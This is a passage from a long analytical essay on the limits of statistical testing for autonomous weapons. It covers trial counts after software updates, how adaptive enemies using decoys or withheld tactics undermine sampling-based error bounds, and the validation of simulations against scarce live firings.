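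Software diversity also requires more testing. If half the fleet runs one version and half runs another, a fault in either can affect at most half the weapons, but each version needs its own 30,000 failure-free trials to support a limit of one failure in 10,000.

### What a software change does to the trial count

Strictly speaking, a software update resets a weapon's trial count to zero. Salako and Zhao describe this rule for nuclear protection systems, where engineers who fix a failure typically start again with new tests. An army that updated its drones every month would need 30,000 new trials a month, which no army could afford.

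Applying trials of an earlier software version to an updated one requires an assumption about how the two versions differ. The strongest assumption is that the update cannot affect which targets the weapon attacks. Engineers might show this for a change to a separate radio, but they could hardly show it for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter the network's response to any image.

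A weaker assumption is that the new version is no worse than the old one. The old bound then still applies, but the programme must add any doubt about the assumption to the 5% risk that the bound was wrong. If engineers are 98% sure that the update did no harm, 95% confidence falls to roughly 93%. To keep 95% confidence, the programme would have needed about 35,000 failure-free trials of the old version. If the doubt exceeds 5%, no number of old trials is enough to reach 95% confidence.

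The updated software also has to be no worse on rare errors, which have little effect on average accuracy. A retrained classifier might recognize more tanks than before but start to mistake one model of ambulance for a rocket launcher.

A programme can replace part of this assumption with evidence by replaying recorded scenes through both versions. Suppose it replays 30,000 scenes drawn at random from the operational profile, and the versions make the same decision every time. With 95% confidence, they differ in fewer than one scene in 10,000. If the old version's error rate is below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the new version's is below two in 10,000, with about 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. But most updates are supposed to change some decisions, and people would have to check each changed decision.

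The usual practice after a change is regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has broken. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues say that regression testing never ends for autonomous systems, and that Directive 3000.09, as it stood in 2018, required it for weapons. It is a good way to catch new faults. But if the tests reuse a fixed set of scenes that the engineers already know, passing them again is not equivalent to passing tests on a fresh random sample of scenes.

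Some weapons may keep learning after they enter service, without a formal update. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, say such systems need periodic regression tests, as well as models that predict how learning might change their behaviour. If each weapon learns separately, the fleet gradually splits into different versions. The original trials tested none of these versions, although they may be less likely to fail all at once.

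## Why an adaptive opponent breaks the sampling assumptions

A software update can make a weapon's trials out of date, and an enemy can do the same just by changing the situations the weapon meets.

An error rate is an average over situations. Suppose that a share *t*ᵢ of the test trials take place in situation *i*, and that the weapon errs there with probability *e*ᵢ. The error rate in testing is then

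*t*₁*e*₁ + *t*₂*e*₂ + *t*₃*e*₃ + …

In war the same situations come up in different shares, *w*ᵢ, and the error rate is

*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + …

An error-free test record puts an upper limit on the error rate under test conditions. That limit applies in war only if each kind of situation makes up the same share of cases as it did in testing, or if testers know how much those shares can differ.

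Nuclear engineers can often make that assumption. Engineers ran the computerized protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives this as an example of statistical reliability testing. Engineers may misjudge how often each type of incident occurs, but a pipe doesn't burst more often because the software handles burst pipes badly. An enemy who chooses decoys, disguises, jamming and hiding places has a strong incentive to pick the ones the weapon handles worst.

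Sparrow and colleagues conclude that statistical sampling will not work for autonomous systems, because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". They mean the distributions of combinations of the machine's internal state, surroundings, mission and training data, and nobody can list all of these combinations, let alone work out how often each will arise. Testers could at least improve their estimates by collecting more data if there were no enemy, but an enemy can change the frequencies in response to those estimates. If an army tests mainly against tanks in open country because it expects to find them there, the enemy has a reason to park them in towns.

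### One untested countermeasure

Suppose the enemy has a jamming technique that the tests never included. It causes the weapon to attack the wrong object 10% of the time, and the enemy uses it in 1% of engagements. The wartime error rate is

0.99 × (error rate in all other engagements) + 0.01 × 0.10

The second term alone is one in 1,000, so the wartime failure rate is at least that high, even if the weapon never fails when the enemy isn't using the technique.

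A programme that had completed 29,956 error-free trials would have claimed an error rate below one in 10,000, when the wartime rate was at least one in 1,000. Running more trials of the same kind would not have helped. Three million trials without an error would support a limit of one in a million for the situations tested, but the wartime rate would be unchanged.

To stay within a limit of one in 10,000, the weapon could face this technique in at most one engagement in 1,000, and only if nothing else caused any errors. Even a rare countermeasure can therefore account for most of the catastrophic errors in a war.

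The 10% is illustrative, and nobody would know the real figure before the war. The jamming might have no effect on the weapon, or it might cause an error every time. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists as one of the main difficulties that "black box" software and AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

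### When war differs from testing by a limited factor

Testers can still make a claim about war if they can limit how different it will be. Suppose no situation is more than *M* times as likely in war as in testing, so that *w*ᵢ is at most *M* × *t*ᵢ for every situation. Replacing each *w*ᵢ by *M* × *t*ᵢ in the wartime sum gives

wartime error rate ≤ *M* × error rate in testing

If *M* is 100, demonstrating a wartime failure rate below one in 1,000 requires demonstrating a rate below one in 100,000 in testing. By the zero-failure formula, this takes about 300,000 error-free trials at 95% confidence, compared with about 3,000 if the wartime and test rates were the same. A wartime limit of one in 10,000 takes about three million.

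Bishop and Povyakalo derive the same scaling for systems that face several types of demand. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five types of demand, but only six tests are of the rarest type, which makes up 0.2% of expected demands. The results support an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the failure probability. If the rarest type turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, the bound rises about 40-fold, to 4%, because six successes are very weak evidence about how the system handles a tenth of its demands.

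The remedy in this example requires relatively few extra tests. With 300 more tests of the rare type, the bound would have risen by a factor of only 2.3. With 300 more tests of each of the five types, or 1,500 in all, the original bound would still hold if any of them became more common by up to ten percentage points. Testers who can name the situations that might become more common can therefore protect their claim by testing those situations far more often than they expect them to occur.

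This doesn't work if the enemy looks for the weapon's weak spot. Suppose a weapon mistakes a bus for a missile launcher whenever camouflage netting hangs over the bus, but makes no other errors. If that scene makes up one in a million test trials, the weapon has about a 74% chance of completing 300,000 trials without an error. If the enemy then hangs netting over a town's streets, so that buses under nets make up 1% of the scenes the weapon encounters, that scene is 10,000 times as common as in testing. The wartime error rate is then one in 100, ten times the limit that the programme thought it had demonstrated with *M* set to 100.

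If the scene never came up in testing, its *t*ᵢ is zero and no finite *M* is large enough. The test results don't show what *M* should be, because *M* is a prediction about the enemy.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) reports that much of the existing work on how machine-learning systems cope with changed conditions makes a similar assumption, that the ratio between new and old frequencies is either bounded or exactly known. The paper's method can estimate ratios that have no upper limit, but it requires examples from the new conditions. Before a war, analysts have no examples of tactics that the enemy hasn't used yet.

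### Testing each known tactic separately

Analysts can also test the weapon against every tactic on a list instead of predicting the mix. Suppose they identify 50 tactics and want to show, with 95% confidence, an error rate below one in 1,000 against each. They would need 2,995 error-free trials per tactic, or about 150,000 in total.

The programme makes its claim only if the weapon passes all 50 tests, so it does not need the stricter standards that statisticians often require for many tests at once, when a few are likely to go wrong by luck. If the weapon's failure rate exceeds the limit against even one tactic, the weapon has at most a 5% chance of passing the trials for that tactic, so its chance of passing all 50 tests is also at most 5%.

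The result holds for any mix of the 50 tactics. If the error rate is below one in 1,000 against each tactic, any weighted average of those rates is also below one in 1,000, so the enemy cannot push the average above that limit by switching between them. This is much more useful to a commander than a bound on the average over a predicted mix.

This test is also expensive and likely to reject good weapons. A weapon with a true error rate of one in 100,000 against every tactic, a hundred times better than required, would have about a 78% chance of failing because it made at least one error in 150,000 trials. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would raise the number of trials to about 1.5 million.

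Testing 50 tactics also doesn't cover all the ways an enemy could combine or vary them. An enemy can jam the weapon's radar and put out decoys at the same time, and 50 tactics make 1,225 pairs. Testing every pair to the same standard would take about 3.7 million trials. Decoys alone could be thousands of different objects, varying in material, shape and position. The trials bound the average failure rate over the versions that testers built, but an enemy can always choose the version that works best.

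Testing a weapon against 50 tactics puts no bound on its error rate against a 51st. If the enemy uses that tactic in 1% of engagements and the weapon errs every time, its wartime error rate is at least 1 in 100, whatever the test results for the other 50.

### Tactics that the enemy saves for the war

No analysis of the test data, however clever, can reveal a weakness to the 51st tactic unless it also uses information from another source.

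Suppose two weapons, A and B, have the same probability of taking each possible action in every situation where the enemy isn't using the new tactic. When the enemy uses it, A never errs and B always does.

The enemy has kept the tactic back, so it appears in none of the trials. In every trial the two weapons have the same probability of producing any given result, and so they have the same probability of producing any given test record:

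P(record | weapon A) = P(record | weapon B)

Any method of analysis is a rule for turning a record into a verdict. Because A and B are equally likely to produce any given record, they are equally likely to receive any given verdict. A method that approves A 95% of the time therefore also approves B 95% of the time.

Testers do no better by choosing each new trial based on earlier results. A and B produce the same early results with the same probabilities, so the testers choose the same next trials for both. Running more trials doesn't help either, because the equation holds for any number of trials.

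A valid procedure for 95% confidence bounds must set its upper limit at or above B's true wartime error rate at least 95% of the time. Since A produces the same records, the procedure must give A limits just as high. If the enemy can use the tactic in every engagement, B's wartime error rate is 100%, so the procedure can give A, a flawless weapon, a limit below 100% no more than 5% of the time. If something restricts the tactic to 1% of engagements, A's limit will still rarely be below 1%.

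Bayesian analysis reaches the same conclusion. The test record multiplies the odds between A and B by the ratio of the two probabilities above, which is 1. An engineer who initially gave the weapon a 20% chance of being like B and an 80% chance of being like A will give the same probabilities after a million error-free trials.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a formal version of this result for adversaries who hold back until a system is certified and can still interfere with it afterwards.

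The argument assumes that the weapon's response to the new tactic is independent of its responses to everything else. Engineers may have good reasons to reject that assumption. They might know from the physics of a sensor that a certain kind of jamming can't affect it, or find by inspecting the software that it ignores the signal in question. Success against 50 varied tactics would also suggest that the weapon will probably cope with a 51st drawn at random from the same pool. But it is much weaker evidence when an enemy who has studied the weapon chooses the 51st because it seems likely to work.

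Armed forces keep some tactics back for war. *JP 3-85*, the US military's joint doctrine on operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, uses the term "wartime reserve modes" for this. These are characteristics and procedures of sensors, weapons, countermeasures and other systems that will help in war if opposing commanders don't know about them, but that an opponent could exploit or neutralize if they did. If the United States plans this way, its testers should expect its enemies to do the same.

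An enemy also has a practical incentive to save new tricks for wartime, since showing one in peacetime may waste it. Maurin (2026) argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that a fake signature may work only during a "window of first exposure", because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognize it. Tactics hidden for this reason are absent from the test record, and so are tactics that nobody planned in advance, such as one a soldier invents in the second month of a war.

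### Enemies who only want to survive

Some enemies might want the weapon to hit a school, as Senator Gallego warned. Most soldiers who try to fool a weapon are trying not to be killed by it, but their efforts change the situations it encounters just as much.

In Ukraine, for example, Russia has sent unarmed decoys on a large scale along with its armed attack drones since 2024. The decoys are made of foam or wood and carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough for defenders to treat them as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half the drones in the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars.

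The purpose is to exhaust Ukraine's air defences, and an accident involving a friendly aircraft would be incidental. But a defence system tested before 2024 would have met few or no such objects, which later made up half of its targets. Even if its error rate per engagement stayed the same, twice as many launches would mean twice as many chances to hit something else.

Decoys on the ground can be more dangerous to bystanders. A loitering munition like the Harpy dives onto radar signals, so an army might protect its radars by scattering cheap transmitters some distance away from them. If one of these transmitters is beside a village road, the munition may work exactly as its designers intended and kill the people on the road.

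Disguise creates a subtler problem because it changes how likely a given sensor image is to show a soldier. Methods for adapting to covariate shift assume that only the frequency of each input changes, while the relationship between an input and the correct answer stays the same. If soldiers switch from armoured vehicles to the same white vans that local farmers drive, an image of a white van that used to almost always show a civilian will now sometimes show a soldier. Reweighting the old test results cannot correct for that change.

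The force using the weapon can then either leave it as it is and let the soldiers through, or set it to attack vans more readily, which will kill some farmers. The weapon's rate of attacks on civilians can rise a great deal even if neither side wanted the farmers dead.

There is still little evidence on how well deception works against automated systems. Maurin's best example is of deceiving people. In January 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call pretending to be in a nearby trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed figures coming out of a bunker there to check. He describes the effect on automated classifiers as his own proposal, not an observed result. He also founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial reason to expect them to work.

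### The error rate as the outcome of a game

In game theory, a player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as the player's own. The wartime error rate of an autonomous weapon likewise depends on the weapon, how its commander uses it, and which tactics the enemy picks, so the weapon has no single error rate that testers could discover by measuring more carefully.

The invented figures below show how far the outcome can be from the test average.

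| Enemy tactic | Share of test trials | Error rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Jamming | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Decoys among civilian traffic | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The average error rate in testing is about one in 8,500. If an enemy always uses decoys, the rate rises to one in 100, about 85 times as high. An enemy who finds that jamming gives better protection might use only jamming, and the rate would then be one in 10,000, slightly lower than in testing. To predict the rate, analysts would need to know what the enemy wants and can do, as well as how the weapon performs.

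The worst-case value is the highest error rate that any tactic on the list produces, here one in 100. This limit holds whatever the enemy wants, and it doesn't require guessing how often each tactic will occur, so it is a better basis for a safety claim than the average. But its usefulness depends on which tactics are listed. If the list included every conceivable tactic, the worst case for almost any weapon would probably be close to 100%, which would be of no use to a commander.

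The error rate also depends on what each side knows. Suppose a weapon can identify targets by radar or by camera. With radar, it errs once in 100 engagements against decoys and once in 10,000 against disguised vehicles. With the camera, the figures are reversed. If the commander always uses radar and the enemy finds out, the enemy will use decoys and the error rate will be one in 100. If the commander instead picks one of the two sensors at random before each engagement, the rate will be about one in 200, or half the worst case, whichever tactic the enemy uses. Testers would have to run trials of all four combinations of sensor and tactic to know this.

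Haugh and colleagues suggest testing the weapon in a simulation where the environment is a "thinking adversary" that learns how to defeat the weapon while the weapon learns to counter it. They recommend adversarial testing because traditional statistical designs can't provide assurance that serious errors are very unlikely in systems with so many possible states.

A search of this kind is a good way to find faults, but it can only show that the worst-case error rate is at least some value. For example, if it finds a tactic that makes the weapon err half the time, the worst-case rate is at least 50%. The rate could still be anything when the search finds no faults, because a real enemy may use a tactic that the simulation didn't include.

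Haugh and colleagues add that people who know the mission have to judge whether each weakness matters. Their example of a tolerable weakness is a fault that appears only in heavy rain at temperatures below −40°C. They also want testers to estimate how probable the dangerous conditions are. That works for weather, but for a tactic testers should ask whether the enemy could create the conditions, since an event that has never happened by chance may become routine once an enemy benefits from causing it.

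### Physical limits, cost and ignorance

The argument so far is about an enemy with unlimited powers, but real enemies are limited by physics, money and poor information. Each of these limits makes some statistical claim possible again, if testers can defend an assumption about it.

Physical limits restrict the tactics an opponent can use. A jammer has a maximum power, and a wooden decoy can't give off the heat of a tank engine without a heat source inside. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive required weapons to function against "adaptive adversaries", and *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) took account of these limits by adding "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A programme therefore doesn't have to show that its weapon could withstand impossible attacks. But someone has to decide what is practicable, and may decide wrongly. Reviewers who had dismissed wooden aircraft as obsolete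 would have missed one of the decoys that Russia now builds.

The cost of a tactic limits the share of engagements in which an enemy can use it. Suppose an enemy can afford $10 million a month for decoys at $10,000 each, and each decoy affects one engagement. That buys 1,000 decoys. If the force fights 30,000 engagements a month, decoys can affect at most 3.3% of them. If the weapon errs in 10% of those 1,000 engagements, its overall error rate is at least one in 300, which is still 33 times a limit of one in 10,000. Tactics that cost almost nothing, such as Maurin's radio call or parking under a bridge, can be used in a much larger share of engagements.

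The enemy's ignorance is the strongest of the three limits at the start of a war. An enemy who doesn't know the weapon's weak spots can't aim for them, and a tactic chosen without that knowledge will usually miss them. If secrecy held, the enemy's choices might be close to random with respect to the weapon's faults, and a bound on the failure rate from varied trials would be much more meaningful.

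An enemy can find a weapon's weak spots without understanding how it works. Suppose 100 enemy units each try a different trick, and one of the tricks makes the weapon attack the wrong object 10% of the time. While only one unit uses that trick, in 1% of engagements, the error rate from this cause is one in 1,000. If that unit loses fewer vehicles than its neighbours, the others may copy the trick without knowing why it works or that it is killing bystanders. If they all do, the error rate rises to one in ten.

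Enemies can also study the weapon directly. JP 3-85 defines "electromagnetic probing" as sending signals into an adversary's systems to learn how they function and what they can do. An enemy who recovers an unexploded munition can examine it for faults that the whole fleet shares. A programme that relies on enemy ignorance also has a reason to keep its test results secret, making its claims harder for outsiders to check.

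### Adaptation by the enemies of ordinary weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons also reply that every weapon ever fielded has faced enemies who adapt. Pilots drop flares to distract heat-seeking missiles, and soldiers have always walked into ambushes. Armies never demanded proof that covered tactics nobody had invented yet, so it seems unfair to demand it now.

This is true, so the withheld-tactic argument proves less than some opponents of autonomous weapons would like. It shows that trials alone cannot support an absolute claim about the wartime error rate. Trials of a rifle platoon have the same limit, and few people conclude from it that armies should not have rifle platoons.

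This reply, however, is evidence of safety only under a further assumption. Suppose tests show that a weapon makes half as many errors as soldiers do. That advantage will last only if the enemy's new tactics harm both about equally. But Haugh and colleagues describe illusions of nearby objects that repeatedly trigger an uncrewed aircraft's collision avoidance, and they think this might be much more effective than the same trick against a human pilot. Other tactics work better against people. For example, a frightened voice on the radio may bring soldiers out of a bunker but have no effect on a machine that doesn't process speech.

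A successful trick may also have different consequences for an autonomous weapon. A flare that fools a heat-seeking missile fired by a pilot at a particular aircraft usually causes a miss, whereas a decoy or disguise that fools a weapon that chooses its own targets can change which target it chooses. The history of countermeasures against guided missiles is therefore mostly a record of lost effectiveness, and it provides limited evidence about attacks on the wrong people.

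### What intelligence can narrow

The most practical reply is that testers can base their assumptions about enemy tactics on what intelligence agencies learn from studying foreign weapons and exercises. US test plans already draw on this work. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a plan should include an approach for demonstrating performance against the threats and countermeasures named in a threat document validated by an intelligence organization.

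If intelligence analysts can say that the enemy will not use any one of the 50 tactics in more than 10% of engagements, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula cuts the trials needed for each tactic from about 3,000 to about 300. The whole programme then needs 15,000 trials instead of 150,000 to show a wartime failure rate below one in 1,000. Because this cuts the cost to a tenth, programme managers will have a strong incentive to believe the analysts.

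The saving depends on the list being complete and the 10% figure being correct. If analysts are only 90% sure that both are true, their doubt lowers the programme's confidence from 95% to about 85%, in the same way that doubt about a software update does.

The gaps in the list are also unlikely to be random. The enemy will try hardest to hide the tactics it expects to work best, so intelligence agencies are most likely to miss those. Even if the list includes 49 of the enemy's 50 tactics, the missing one may cause most of the errors.

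The Pentagon's test rules partly account for this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep a separate set of test data that developers never see. The set uses existing scenarios, such as those prepared for defence planning, but must also include examples unlike the training data, and it is supposed to grow over time. Testers may also measure how the AI model performs under adversarial attack. These precautions are sensible, especially withholding the data from developers, who might otherwise tune the weapon to pass. But testers choose the unfamiliar examples, so the results show how the weapon handles surprises that its own side thought of. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature.

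A list of tactics needs regular updating, and the Defense Science Board (2024) has called for the Pentagon to move to continuous testing and continuous assessment of adversary capabilities. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants the same. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he says "the adversary always gets a vote" and predicts that military AI will become outdated in a conflict unless its makers update it every few hours or days.

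Fast updates would limit how long any one enemy tactic works. If a force fights 1,000 engagements a day and a new tactic causes an error in 1% of them, it can expect ten errors a day until someone notices and fixes the fault. Fixing it in two days instead of 30 would prevent about 280 errors, assuming the fix works and the enemy doesn't have another tactic ready.

It also leaves very little time to test the fix. Shanahan doubts that every update could go back to a central test facility "in the heat of war", and wonders whether front-line units should have their own qualified AI testers. Such a tester might manage 30 trials against the new decoy in an afternoon. If the weapon passed them all, the tester could say with 95% confidence that its error rate against that decoy is below about 10%.

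## What simulation and non-firing trials can add to scarce live firings

Testers may be able to run thirty trials of a cheap drone in an afternoon, but it can take years to fire an expensive missile that many times. Programmes therefore rely on simulation and on trials in which the weapon picks a target but nobody fires it. Both can produce thousands of results quickly. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the results match real engagements, and testers have few real engagements for comparison.

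### How few live firings there are

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports every year on tests of major weapons. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* lists 22 test events for the US network of missile-defence radars and interceptors in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Only three involved firing a live interceptor. In December 2024 the Missile Defense Agency hit a ballistic missile target with a Standard Missile-3 Block IIA fired from Guam. In May two destroyers fired an older version of that missile at ballistic targets during a NATO exercise. In June the Army fired a Patriot missile at a manoeuvring target that carried jamming equipment. The other 19 events were ground tests, cyber tests, computer runs and events in which sensors tracked or observed real objects.

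Newer weapons have even shorter records. The US Navy's AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on enemy radars as the Harpy does, succeeded in one of its three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025, according to FlightGlobal. The YFQ-42A, a drone General Atomics built to accompany crewed fighters, has fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports a similar live-fire event in July with Anduril, a rival maker.

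Demonstrating with 95% confidence that a weapon makes at most one catastrophic error in 10,000 engagements requires 29,956 error-free trials. With three error-free firings, one can conclude only that the error rate is at most 63%, at the same confidence. At three firing events a year, the missile defenders would need about 10,000 years to complete the required trials, even if all the events had tested the same interceptor, which they did not.

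These few firings are also not a random sample of combat conditions. DOT&E says the Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new feature rather than to reproduce combat. This is reasonable, because a programme needs to know whether the new part works at all, but such tests do not meet the zero-failure formula's assumption that trials come from the operational profile.

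Combat has added some firings. US destroyers and land-based batteries engaged Iranian missiles in 2024 and 2025, and DOT&E describes the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real-world events as highly valuable. Patriot has also been used in combat in Ukraine, but DOT&E says it has no access to the Army's data for assessing the system's performance there.

DOT&E lists range safety, security and logistics alongside cost as limits on live testing, so more money would help only up to a point. Security matters especially when a weapon has countermeasures and special modes that its owner wants to hide, because a foreign intelligence service may be watching the range.

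### How officials accredit a simulation

Simulations that support official tests are subject to rules on verification, validation and accreditation. DoD Instruction 5000.61 sets the general requirements, and MIL-STD-3022 specifies the documentation. In December 2024 the department added DoD Manual 5000.102, which covers simulation in operational and live-fire tests, alongside its manual on AI-enabled systems.

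Suppose an army wants to use a simulation to estimate how often a loitering munition would dive onto a civilian vehicle in a desert town by day. The programme first writes down that intended use and decides how closely the simulation must match reality. It should set this standard before anyone compares the two, because afterwards people will be tempted to accept whatever gap they found.

The next step is verification, in which engineers check that the software does what its designers intended. If the design assumes that a radar signal weakens with the square of the distance, they check that the code applies that rule correctly. They don't yet check whether the rule holds on a street lined with metal roofs.

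Validation checks how accurately a simulation represents the real world for its stated use. The evidence can include live firings, laboratory measurements of the seeker (the sensor that guides the munition) and recordings of real scenes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible" and calls for rigorous statistical comparison of simulated predictions with physical tests.

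Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a stated use. In operational testing, the service's operational test agency normally makes that decision. If the programme is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E must also approve the use of the simulation. MIL-STD-3022 provides formats for four documents: an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, and a report for each. A reader told that a simulation is "accredited" should ask for the two reports, which should state its limits and known faults.

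Accreditation does not give a simulation an error rate. It also covers only the stated use, so a model accredited for estimating how often an interceptor hits its target may be unsuitable for estimating how often it picks the wrong one. Missile defence has had trouble even with the first kind of estimate. DOT&E reports that independent accreditation has sped up but that significant gaps remain, including the lack of an accredited Patriot model. The Missile Defense Agency also withdrew funding in fiscal 2024 from a simulation of the whole network, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the network's effectiveness without one.

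Validation is harder for weapons that use machine learning. Engineers can normally infer performance between test points if they can describe how it varies from one to the next. Machine learning has no underlying theory to support this, and small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in output, according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental-test office (DTE&A). A match at 20 test points is therefore weaker evidence about performance between them. DTE&A still plans to rely more on simulation because it considers comprehensive testing unrealistic, but it says it has no formally approved policy yet.

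### The F-35 simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment is probably the best-known recent attempt to replace flights that testers could not arrange. The F-35 fighter has to survive dense, modern air defences, and the Pentagon could not assemble enough of these on an outdoor range. Its testers therefore had pilots fly missions together against simulated threats, using linked simulators at Patuxent River in Maryland. The results were to supplement open-air flights.

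The test consisted of 64 scored missions, called "Runs for Score". They were due to finish in September 2020, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*, but pilots flew the last one on 21 September 2023. The Air Force's operational test centre, AFOTEC, says delays continued until late 2022, when the F-35 operational test team recommended a "non-traditional" approach to accreditation. Members of that team joined the group doing verification and validation, and took over management of the simulator programme. An executive committee accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, three weeks before the last mission. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

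The new arrangement evidently got the work moving. It also made the people who needed the simulator for their test partly responsible for getting it approved, which is a problem if accreditation is meant to be independent. But operational testers know better than most contractors what a realistic mission looks like.

The 64 missions were meant to measure how well the F-35 fights and survives, and were too few to reveal much about rare errors. If each had counted as one trial and none had included an attack on the wrong aircraft, the upper bound on the rate of such attacks would have been about 4.6%. Pilots fly these missions in real time, so nobody could run 30,000 of them. An autonomous weapon is easier to test in large numbers of simulated battles because its software can run all night without a pilot.

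The simulator also has to match the aircraft's current software. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, engineers began adding a model of the next software version in August 2024, and the programme planned to accredit it in early fiscal 2027, more than two years later. Simulation results for earlier versions would have been a poor substitute, because in fiscal 2025 testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the new software's capabilities, many of them about functions that had worked in previous versions. If the makers of an autonomous weapon updated it every few days, as Shanahan expects in a conflict, and accreditation took this long, the accredited simulator would always model an outdated version.

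### What 20 matching firings can support

Suppose a programme carries out 20 live firings, simulates each one beforehand, and finds that the weapon does what the simulation predicted every time. Let the mismatch rate, *m*, be the chance that the weapon and the simulation behave differently in a randomly chosen engagement. With no mismatches in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on *m* is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

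The programme then simulates many millions of engagements and finds a simulated error rate, *s*, of one in a million. When the real weapon makes an error, either the simulation makes the same error or the two have behaved differently. Therefore

real error rate ≤ *s* + *m*

The first term is one in a million and the second could be as high as 14%, so the upper limit on the real error rate is still about 14%. Running the simulation for another year would barely lower that limit, because it would shrink only the first term.

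On this reasoning alone, the simulation has added nothing. Twenty live firings without an error would have supported a 14% limit without it. To bring *m* below one in 10,000, the programme would need 29,956 live firings that all matched, and it had hoped to use simulation to avoid firing that many.

A simulation that is wrong about one engagement in 20 would still match all 20 live firings about 36% of the time.

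The US Navy has had to validate a simulation with even less. It wanted to know how likely a warship is to destroy every cruise missile in a raid, including types of missile that test ranges don't have. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) asks how testers can validate the Navy's model with four live test events. Its answer is to compare measurements taken along the way, such as the distance at which the ship first detects the missile, using a regression:

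detection range = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (live or simulated) + *β*₂ × (type of missile) + *β*₃ × (both together) + random variation

If the simulation is accurate, *β*₁ and *β*₃ should be close to zero. *β*₁ measures the general gap between live and simulated results, and *β*₃ measures whether that gap differs between missiles.

A distance carries much more information than a yes or no because it shows how far off the simulation was and in which direction. But a comparison based on only four live events can still miss a large error. Suppose detection ranges vary with a standard deviation of 5 km, and the simulation is wrong by 5 km on average. The mean of four live results has a standard error of 2.5 km, so a conventional test at the 5% level would miss the error about half the time, even with unlimited simulated runs. Analysts who report that live and simulated results are "statistically indistinguishable"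 should also report how large a difference they could have detected.

### Arguments that could narrow the gap

A programme can do better than the 14% limit if it knows something about how the simulation goes wrong.

Analysts could try to show that the simulation's errors are small compared with the safety margin. Suppose an interceptor in the simulation passes a friendly aircraft with 50 metres to spare, and the live firings suggest that real and simulated positions differ with a standard deviation of 10 metres and no bias. A collision would require a difference of at least five standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal curve, the chance of one that large in the dangerous direction is about one in 3.5 million. If analysts know only the average and the standard deviation, the chance could be as high as one in 26.

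Twenty firings reveal almost nothing about such extreme differences, so the case has to rest on physics. For example, a missile's fins limit how fast it can turn, and its fuel limits how far it can go. This kind of argument is much weaker for identification, because a classifier can switch from "bus" to "missile launcher" after a slight change in the image, without any intermediate error that would have warned the testers.

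Testers can also simulate less of the system. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the weapon's real computer and software receive simulated inputs, so testers do not have to trust a model of the software. The Missile Defense Agency ran five ground tests of this kind in fiscal 2025. Testers still need to check the simulated inputs, but they can do that without firing anything. If they record a random sample of 30,000 real scenes from the operational profile, build a simulated copy of each, and get the same decision from the software every time, they can claim with 95% confidence that the copies change its decision in fewer than one scene in 10,000. Live firings would then need to cover only what happens after launch.

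Engineers might also argue that most mismatches are harmless, since a munition that lands two metres from its predicted point usually still hits the right truck. If they could show that at most one mismatch in 1,000 leads to a catastrophic error, the 14% would shrink to 1.4 in 10,000. The one-in-1,000 figure would be hard to justify, because twenty firings without a mismatch provide no examples of what mismatches do.

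None of these arguments covers a tactic that neither the simulation nor the firings included.

### Sampling rare failures more often

Even a perfect simulation can waste nearly all its computing time on engagements where nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling deals with this by simulating dangerous situations more often than they would occur in practice and then giving each resulting error less weight.

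Suppose a bus partly hidden by smoke appears in one in 10,000 engagements in the operational profile. If the weapon attacks the bus in 1% of those engagements and makes no other errors, its overall error rate is one in a million. Testers who drew scenes at random would need about 100 million simulated engagements to see 100 errors.

If they instead make half of all their simulated scenes smoky buses, they need only 20,000 runs, of which 10,000 contain the bus and about 100 end in an error. The weight of each error is the scene's true frequency divided by its frequency in the simulation:

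(1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/5,000

The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs:

(100 × 1/5,000) ÷ 20,000 = 1 in a million

The testers have reached the correct answer with one five-thousandth of the computing, and with about the same precision.

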